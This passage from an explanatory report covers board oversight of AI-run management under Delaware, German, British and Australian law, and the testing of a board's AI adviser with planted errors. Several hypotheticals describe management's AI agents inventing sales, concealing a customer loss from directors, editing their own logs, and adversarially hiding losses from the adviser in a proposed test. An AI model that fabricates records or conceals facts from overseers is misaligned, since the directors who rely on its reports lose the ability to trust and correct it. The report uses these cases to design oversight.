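Directors can't stay on the board and let the adviser decide, either. In Grimes v. Donald (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors may not give up their core duties in managing a company, although they may make commitments that limit their later choices. If Alder's board promised to buy every company that its adviser rated above 80 out of 100, shareholders could argue that it had given up its own judgment. It would be much safer for the board to require the adviser to check a target's main contracts before any vote on an acquisition, because the directors would still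 make the decision.

### What directors can see

Under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code, any director may examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to a director's job. If management refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. At Alder, one director with doubts about Brook could demand the notes of the plant visits even if the other nine trusted the chief executive. A director can see records without the board majority that Arthur Goldberg needed to get his staff of experts at TWA. However, section 220(d) doesn't require the company to pay for an adviser to read them.

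It is also unclear whether a director may use software to read the records. The section allows shareholders to inspect records through an "attorney or other agent" but has no such wording for directors. A court could still permit it, perhaps on condition that the files stay on Alder's own servers. A right to examine records for a particular purpose may not include a permanent live connection to them, so a level 4 adviser, which watches continuously, would need the support of the whole board.

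The chief executive of an American company usually sits on its board, and so has the same right to information as any other director. That right could extend to the adviser's briefings and the record of what the outside directors asked. In Kalisman v. Friedman (2013), the Court of Chancery accepted that a board can openly form a special committee that has its own lawyers and keeps their advice from the other directors. Alder's outside directors could set up such a committee before the adviser starts work on Brook. This would clearly help protect legal advice, but it is less certain to protect ordinary business analysis.

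### When directors may rely on an adviser

Delaware's Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on what its officers, employees and board committees present to them. It also covers information from "any other person", if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within that person's expertise and if the person was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. Directors use this rule when they consult lawyers, economists, investment bankers and professors, as Uebler (2020) notes in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law*.

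When an AI system briefs directors directly, how much protection they get depends on whether it can be such a person. The table applies the rule to different sources for the claim that Brook's largest customer will renew.

| Source of the claim | Does section 141(e) cover it? |
|---|---|
| A signed renewal in the company's files | Yes, as a company record |
| The finance chief, who has checked the AI's work | Yes, as an officer |
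| An accounting firm that used AI and signed the report | Yes, if the subject is within its expertise and the company chose it with care |
| The board's AI adviser, directly | Unsettled |
| Management's AI agents, directly | Unsettled, since they are not clearly officers or employees |

An article on Mondaq argues that AI isn't a person in this sense, because it can't exercise professional judgment or take legal responsibility. On that view, directors would have to rely on the humans who use and validate it. The law journal article *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) also examines how the rule applies to algorithms.

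The opposite view has some merit. The rule encourages directors to get expert advice, and a well-tested AI adviser may be more accurate than many consultants. The law also already treats companies as persons, although they aren't human. But a company, unlike an AI system, can pay damages for bad advice.

Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies expands the word "person" to include an AI agent, but only when the word refers to the manager of one of these new companies. This change would probably be unnecessary if the ordinary meaning already covered software. Alder's board would be wise to assume that it doesn't, and to have a qualified human check and present the most important findings.

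That human has to do some real checking. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, based largely on a 20-minute talk by a chief executive who knew little about its terms. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk didn't qualify as a report they could rely on. An executive who forwards the adviser's conclusion without understanding it would give Alder's directors little more protection.

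Losing the protection of section 141(e) doesn't make directors liable. Delaware courts generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls this the business judgment rule. Since 1986 the state has also let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for bad faith, and most large companies have done so. If Alder's directors honestly trusted a bad AI forecast and overpaid for Brook, they probably wouldn't have to pay damages.

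### The duty to have a reporting system

Directors can act in bad faith by failing to oversee the company. Under the Caremark rule, named after a 1996 case, this happens when they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or when they have one and consciously ignore it.

In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), shareholders sued after a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell killed three people. They alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety: it had no committee for it and no regular schedule for discussing it, and worrying test results that management received never reached the directors. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough to dismiss the case, because food safety was the most important risk for a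 company that made only ice cream.

A level 1 adviser, which reads only board papers, couldn't have found those test results, but it might have noticed that the papers never mentioned food safety. A level 3 adviser with access to the laboratory's records could have found the results.

AI-run management makes this work more important. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have oversight duties too, including a duty to report serious warning signs to the board. If Alder replaces its head of manufacturing with an AI agent, the directors lose someone who could be sued for staying silent about a dangerous pump.

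A board can use AI as part of its reporting system without understanding how the model works internally. Some errors are inevitable, but the board must make an honest effort to design, validate and supervise the system, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). Courts have not yet tested this reading. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim over a board's failure to oversee AI risk.

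### Could an ignored warning count against directors?

It could, but much depends on what the warning is about. Suppose the adviser tells Alder's directors in October that orders from Brook's largest customer have fallen by a third. They read the message, ask no questions and buy Brook. That looks like poor business judgment, and Delaware courts rarely treat a failure to foresee business losses as bad faith. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market.

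If the adviser instead warns that Alder's agents have invented $3 million of sales, directors who ignore the warning face a much greater risk of liability. Ignoring evidence of fraud is close to the central case covered by the Caremark rule, and the adviser's log may record exactly who opened the warning and when.

Shareholders must show that the directors consciously ignored a warning, which is harder if it arrived among a hundred false ones. It may also be hard to reconstruct why the adviser raised it. WilmerHale's *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (2026) points out that AI systems are often black boxes, so it is difficult to tell which inputs led to a result.

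Under Marchand, having no way to hear about a critical risk can itself be a breach, which is a good reason for a nervous board not to avoid warnings by going without an adviser. The log can also help careful directors, for example by proving that they asked management about the $3 million the next morning.

The closest ruling so far, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), concerns a chief executive's use of a chatbot. The game company Krafton had bought the studio Unknown Worlds and could owe the sellers up to $250 million more under an earnout, an extra payment that depends on later results. Krafton's lawyers warned its chief executive that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause wouldn't cancel the earnout and would create legal and reputational risks. He then asked a chatbot for help, according to *Chatbot Conversations Evidenced Pretextual Nature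 of Buyer’s Conduct* (2026).

Potomac Law's *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (2026) reports that Krafton's chief executive followed ChatGPT's advice and that the judge used his queries as evidence of his motive. The court found that the dismissals breached the contract. It reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period by 258 days. Krafton's chief executive admitted deleting the relevant ChatGPT logs, but Van Ness Feldman's *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom* notes that an AI-generated strategy document remained and that the court quoted it at length.

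Krafton shows that a court will read conversations with an AI system to find out what somebody knew and wanted. If an Alder director asks the adviser how to describe Brook so that shareholders won't notice the customer problem, the question could be more damaging evidence against the director than any answer the adviser gives. But Krafton was a contract dispute, so it doesn't settle when an ignored AI warning proves a director's bad faith.

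### Can the board keep its conversations private?

Directors can't count on their exchanges with the adviser staying confidential. Under Delaware's section 220, shareholders with a proper purpose may inspect materials the board received for its decisions, which probably include a briefing the adviser wrote for the vote on Brook. A director's private questions are less likely to qualify. But once a lawsuit is under way, each side can usually demand any relevant record that isn't privileged.

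Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential requests for legal advice out of evidence. The work product doctrine protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither protected a defendant's conversations with the public version of Claude.

Prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defense and later gave them to his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

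Rakoff gave several reasons for letting prosecutors read Heppner's conversations with Claude. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. The conversations weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. The documents also didn't become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. But Rakoff suggested that if the lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, like an outside professional who helps a lawyer.

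Lawyers disagree about how far the Heppner ruling goes. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) says that using AI on a legal matter does not automatically lose the privilege. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also applies to some business tools that let nonlawyers ask legal questions, and suggests making such chatbots agents of the company's lawyers. Curl and Kshirsagar, in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026), call the ruling flawed and worry that it will discourage people from using AI to get legal help. Other courts don't have to follow it, and AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists Warner v. Gilbarco, in which a court protected AI-assisted work product.

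The dispute hardly matters for most of what a board's adviser does. A conversation about whether Brook's customer will renew isn't a request for legal advice, whichever system is used, because renewal is a business question. But whether the contract lets the customer cancel when Brook changes owners is a legal question. Alder's directors would have a better claim to privilege if their lawyer directed the adviser's work on it, using a system whose terms keep the material confidential.

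Using a consumer chatbot can also put legal privilege at risk. Rakoff held that if Heppner had typed privileged information into Claude, he would have given up the privilege by sharing it. The privilege in a memo from Alder's lawyers belongs to the company, and one director normally can't give it up alone. But if a director pasted the memo into a personal chatbot account, Alder's opponents could argue that it was no longer confidential.

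### Germany, Britain and Australia

German law comes closer to providing for a board-side adviser. A large German company has a management board and a supervisory board that oversees it, and nobody may sit on both. Section 111 of the Stock Corporation Act lets the supervisory board inspect the company's books, records and assets and appoint experts for specific tasks. If Alder were German, its supervisory board could commission an AI-assisted review of Brook, and the chief executive could not use a seat on that board to demand the results.

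The phrase "specific tasks" fits a review of one acquisition better than an adviser that monitors everything all year. Supervisory board members also can't delegate their duties to others. In its Hertie judgment of 1982, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that each member must know enough to understand the company's ordinary business without outside help. A member who couldn't understand the accounts without an AI adviser would fall short of that standard.

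British and Australian law puts more emphasis on the individual director's judgment. Under section 173 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, directors must exercise independent judgment. They may take advice, but must decide for themselves whether to follow it. In 1999, after one trader's hidden losses had destroyed Barings Bank, an English court held that directors may delegate, but must keep supervising and must know enough about the business to do so. The ruling would apply just as naturally to directors who delegate trading to an AI agent.

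Australia's Corporations Act presumes that a director's reliance on an expert is reasonable only if the director acted in good faith and independently assessed the advice. The directors in ASIC v Healey had approved accounts that listed about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The court held that they had to read and understand the accounts themselves. It rejected their complaint about the volume of board papers because a board can control how much information it receives. An adviser's summary can help a director find the debt, but the director must still read the accounts.

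### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware may soon allow companies with no board. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated June 2, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage without routine human supervision. The law professors John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller had earlier discussed companies without human directors.

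As of November 19, nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature, Quinn reports. It would need votes from three fifths of the members of each house. In October, James Comer, chair of the US House oversight committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

Delaware's secretary of state and the founder of Norm Ai, the company leading the state's partnership with industry, argue for the new entity in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They say that AI agents will do business with or without a legal form, and that having one gives courts and injured parties somebody to hold responsible. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* calls it a catch that the official who would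 run the program wrote the proposal with the founder of the firm building it.

AICs would operate only in a supervised program lasting 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test. Each AIC would have a single owner, called the member, which in the program would be a Delaware company or similar entity acting through a human representative. The member would fund the AIC, choose the AI agent and be able to change it, and would need the technical means to shut the agent down. The member would also owe the AIC duties of loyalty and care.

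If Alder put its spare-parts business into an AIC, it could, as the member, see any record the AIC keeps without giving a reason. The agent would have to keep a signed record of each of its actions, and Alder would have to keep the test's records for at least two years after the test ended. A level 3 adviser needs this kind of access, which is broader than a director's right under section 220(d).

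The weakness is that the agent would write and sign the record of its own conduct, including any invented purchases like Vendo's. The draft doesn't require an independent auditor, a copy of the logs that the agent can't edit or an adviser for the human representative. It doesn't forbid them either, so Alder could add them at its own expense. One important requirement is that the AIC hold a minimum amount of cash, which Alder could check from outside because the AIC's bank can confirm the balance.

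State officials would provide some independent checking, as they could demand records, suspend the test and order the AIC to close. But under the draft, Delaware's public disclosure law wouldn't cover the records they receive, so a supplier or researcher couldn't use it to examine the agent's conduct. The officials would have to publish a final report after the program ended.

Another clause presumes that an AI agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive. If an AIC's agent forgot a staff rule that was still in its files, as Luna did, a court would probably presume that the AIC knew the rule. This presumption would help an injured employee afterwards, but it wouldn't alert the human representative to the rule in time to prevent the harm.

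The draft does give the member a reason to look at the records. The member would normally be shielded from the AIC's debts, but not if it allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Since Alder could read every record, a creditor might argue that it should have known what they showed. State senator Stephanie Hansen told Delaware News that the framework would let the state test AI agents in corporate governance. The draft requires AI only on the management side.

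## How could a board set up its adviser and test whether it works?

Alder's directors would have to decide who hires the adviser, which provider it uses, what it may read, who sees its work and who checks it. In Deloitte's survey, 51% of public companies had no policy or practice even for directors' own use of AI, and only 8% expected anyone to review the AI's output or check its accuracy. Published guidance helps with parts of each decision, but most of it concerns tools that read board papers rather than advisers that search ledgers and logs.

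### Who hires and pays for it

If management chooses the adviser, it can choose a weak one, and if it controls the budget, it can cut the adviser's funding later. US rules for listed companies already put the audit committee in charge of the auditor. Under eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, the committee may also hire other advisers it needs for its duties, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate. If Alder were listed, the committee could probably sign the $50,000 contract itself and have the company pay. But a review of Brook might go beyond the committee's duties and need the full board's approval.

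Internal auditors, who check a company's controls all year, are another useful model. The Institute of Internal Auditors says in its *Chief Audit Executive’s Guide to Domain III* (2024) that the head of internal audit should report directly to the board, and that the board should take an active part in appointing, evaluating and removing that person. Management can remove an AI adviser more quietly than an audit head, by letting the license lapse or moving the adviser to a cheaper AI model. Alder's contract could require the committee chair's signature for any such change, though this goes beyond the published guidance.

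Setting up the adviser mainly takes directors' time, since someone on the committee has to compare vendors and read a software contract. Directors who know little about software may still ask the chief technology officer which product to buy. APRA (2026), Australia's regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, found that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries. Company lawyers may not help much either. DeNicola and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of directors said their general counsel gave the board little or no support on AI.

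### Which provider it uses

Using a different AI provider from management's slightly reduces the errors the two systems share, and it keeps the adviser working if management's provider fails. In late 2025, APRA examined a group of large financial companies and found that some depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. Few had tested a plan for replacing a critical provider. AI built into other software also made it hard to see which models a company relied on. Alder's contract should therefore name the model behind the adviser. The board could also rehearse a switch once a year by giving a backup system the papers from an old deal.

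Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026), guidance from a law firm, recommends contracts that give the company audit rights and notice of security breaches, and that bar the vendor from training models on the company's data. APRA found little evidence of specific terms on model updates. Alder needs such a term because test results for the old model may not hold for the new one. A second provider adds connections to maintain and another firm that holds confidential data.

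### What it may read

Published guidance conflicts on access to company information. *AI use by directors and boards*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), says software should limit directors to what their role requires, such as current and past board papers. The limit is meant to preserve the "deliberate information asymmetry" between the board and management. AICD worries that directors with detailed operating data will start doing management's job, damage their relationship with the executives and increase their own legal risk.

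IIA, by contrast, wants internal auditors to have unrestricted access to data, records, staff and property. It warns that senior managers who restrict that access may be worried about a risk they don't want the board to know about.

In an AICD example of narrow access, directors considering an acquisition in Asia question a board-only AI model that holds old board packs, minutes and strategic plans. They learn that an earlier board considered a similar deal, and they ask management for another paper. With the same access, Alder's directors could learn that the company had once turned Brook down, but not that Brook's orders have fallen since the summer.

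Letting the adviser read more than the directors do would address both concerns, though neither guide suggests it. The adviser could have read-only access to the ledgers, contracts, sales email and agents' logs, while directors would see only its findings and the records that support them, so they would not need to browse the price list or the staff's messages. The board's resolution should list every system the adviser may search, and the committee chair should get an alert if anyone disconnects one.

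Connecting all these systems takes work, and an adviser that can read everything is an attractive target for hackers. It still can't find a remark that nobody wrote down, and it may treat a false record as true.

### Who sees its questions and findings

AICD sees a possible benefit in feeding the questions directors ask their AI tools into the AI system management uses to write board papers, so that the papers improve over time. If Alder's directors keep asking about contract renewals, the agents will start to cover renewals in the papers. But the agents could also learn which subjects the directors never ask about.

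In executive sessions, outside directors meet without management. Goodwin recommends keeping material from these sessions away from managers and from directors who are also executives. A poorly configured AI system can expose this material by accident. In *Using AI on board papers* (Bolton, 2026), the lawyer Valeska Bloch warns that a company's own AI system may make board papers accessible to staff unless it has proper barriers.

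But management should usually see the findings, because many will concern simple mistakes. The IIA says the head of internal audit should typically discuss matters with senior management before taking them to the board, except for sensitive ones, such as those about a senior manager. Alder's adviser could send an apparent slip in the Brook forecast to both the finance chief and the committee chair, but send suspected fraud only to the chair. Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* recommends that managers and directors be open with each other about whether and how they have used AI. Directors can tell managers how they used the adviser without sharing the questions they asked it.

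The board also has to decide how long to keep the adviser's records. Goodwin favors deleting them on a regular schedule, with deletion stopping automatically when a legal case requires the company to preserve evidence. The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales deletes the papers it gives its AI board adviser, Alice, after each meeting, according to AICD. Deletion limits leaks, but if Alder deletes everything, it can't later find out whether the adviser missed the customer's departure or the directors ignored its warning. As a compromise, the board could keep findings and test results longer than the directors' questions.

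### Which humans check its work

In the Australian case ASIC v Bekier, the judge saw "nothing objectionable" in using AI to help with board materials, but held that directors can't delegate their duty of care. The New Zealand Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026) adds that liability depends on what directors actually knew and how well they decided. Directors therefore need a way to tell when the adviser is wrong.

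A board could train its directors to check its adviser's work. The telecommunications company Telstra built an AI agent for its board, and Bolton reports that every director had to complete a course that covered how to evaluate AI output before using it. Alder's directors, however, don't have time to trace every finding back to a ledger. AICD expects company secretaries to become more important as gatekeepers, but secretaries usually work for management.

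The head of internal audit is a better choice because that person already has a direct line to the board. But APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills to assess AI, so Alder might add an outside specialist for two days a month. At $2,000 a day, the specialist would cost $48,000 a year, almost as much as the adviser.

The specialist should also examine a random sample of claims that the adviser accepted, because checking only the claims it flagged can't reveal what it missed. A human checker can start to trust the adviser too much, especially after months without finding a mistake. A Mondaq article on English law recommends that board minutes record how directors satisfied themselves that the AI's output was reliable.

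### Testing it with planted errors

Goodwin tells directors to test AI output, and AICD warns against using a tool during meetings before anyone has tested its accuracy. Neither explains how to measure what a tool misses. A board could plant errors in sample board papers and count how many the adviser finds.

Suppose an outside accountant takes the papers from one of Alder's old acquisitions and plants 20 mistakes and omissions in them, for example by changing the end date of a contract, raising a growth rate and deleting a page about falling orders. The adviser then reviews the papers with its usual instructions.

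The accountant should write the scoring rules before the test. "The company depends on a few customers" shouldn't count as finding the deleted page, because an adviser could write that about many companies. To test a level 3 adviser, the accountant can remove a warning from the board paper but leave it in the source data. If the adviser doesn't find the warning, the cause may be poor analysis or a missing connection to the data, and the board needs to know about either.

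If the adviser finds 15 of the 20 errors, its detection rate is 75%. But 20 is a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is wide, from about 51% to 91%. The adviser might therefore miss almost half of such errors, or fewer than one in ten. Finding 60 of 80 would give the same rate but narrow the interval to about 64% to 84%.

A test this small is also a poor way to choose between vendors. Suppose a rival finds 12 of the same 20 errors, and the first adviser found those 12 and three more. Even if the two were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that one of them found all three of the errors on which they differ.

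The accountant must also count false alarms, because an adviser that objected to every sentence would find every planted error. The table compares two advisers on papers with 20 planted errors and 480 correct claims.

| Adviser | Planted errors found | Correct claims flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| B | 18 | 120 | 13% |

Adviser B finds three more errors, but the directors would have to look into 110 more false alarms. Errors are rarer in real papers, so a smaller share of either adviser's alarms would be correct. If only five of 500 claims are wrong, adviser A will find about four and raise about ten false alarms, so fewer than a third of its alarms will be correct. Someone must also check each alarm before calling it false, because old board papers may contain mistakes that nobody planted.

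Planted errors are probably easier to find than deliberate concealment. An accountant who changes one date usually leaves other pages that contradict it, whereas an agent hiding a customer's departure can adjust the forecast, the summary and the visit notes so they all agree. The accountant also isn't trying to beat the adviser, and can plant only the kinds of error they think of. The directors should therefore treat the 75% as a best case.

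For a harder test, the board could tell a copy of management's agents to edit the papers from an old deal to hide the loss of a large customer. The copy could revise the papers several times in response to the adviser's comments. The test should run on a separate system so that the agents that manage Alder don't learn what worked.

APRA considers occasional, sample-based checks a poor fit for AI models, which can change or get worse over time. A planted-error test is that kind of check, so Alder should repeat it with new errors every quarter and after each model update. Four tests a year would give the board results on 80 errors, but it could combine the results only if the adviser hadn't changed between tests. If each test took an accountant five days at $2,000 a day, the four would cost $40,000.

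### Other ways to spend the money

Including the outside specialist and the four tests, the adviser would cost Alder about $138,000 a year, plus the cost of connecting it to the company's systems. A full-time human analyst would cost about $300,000. The analyst is the better choice when the important facts aren't in the files, which is more likely at a company that people still run.

The board could also pay an outside firm to audit the managing agents. The auditors would check how often the agents make mistakes, what their software permissions allow and whether their logs match what they did. An audit is a better use of money when the agents make thousands of similar decisions, because correcting one faulty pricing rule, for example, corrects every price that depends on it. A yearly audit would do little to help the directors with the vote on Brook, a single decision they must make by a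 set date.

Limits on the agents' authority work even if nobody detects a mistake. If Mona, the agent that runs the Stockholm café, had needed approval to order more than a month's supply of anything, it couldn't have bought 6,000 napkins on its own. Limits are the best choice for large or hard-to-reverse actions. They also suit very small companies that can't afford much else.

Regulators and directors' institutes are starting to advise on such limits. The New Zealand institute's *When AI changes how boards assess value* says directors need to understand what authority an AI system has, what it can access, how management will notice unexpected behavior and when someone must step in. Singapore's financial regulator issued guidelines in October 2026 that cover AI agents and take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.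 A related framework, SAFR, covers how agents get authorization for their actions, when human oversight begins and what the system records about important decisions, according to Fintech News Singapore.

Alder's limits should apply to totals as well as single decisions. For example, the agents could need the board's approval to cut average prices by more than 3% in a quarter, which would stop a price war made up of tiny cuts. The software has to enforce this rule, because an agent can forget an instruction, as Luna forgot its own staff handbook.

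Every limit also takes up human attention. If Alder's agents make 20,000 decisions a month and 1% need approval, at ten minutes each, someone will spend 33 hours a month on approvals and may start granting them without proper review. Limits also don't help directors judge the decisions that reach them. Any sensible limit would require the board to approve the purchase of Brook, but the directors would still have to decide whether to believe the forecast.

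Limits and an adviser therefore work well together, because the limits delay the largest decisions while the adviser examines the case for them. An outside audit also makes the adviser more reliable if it confirms that the logs the adviser reads are complete. An analyst can follow up what the adviser finds, even if Alder can afford one for only a few days a month. If the adviser notices that orders from Brook's largest customer have fallen by a third, the analyst can call people in the pump trade and ask why.
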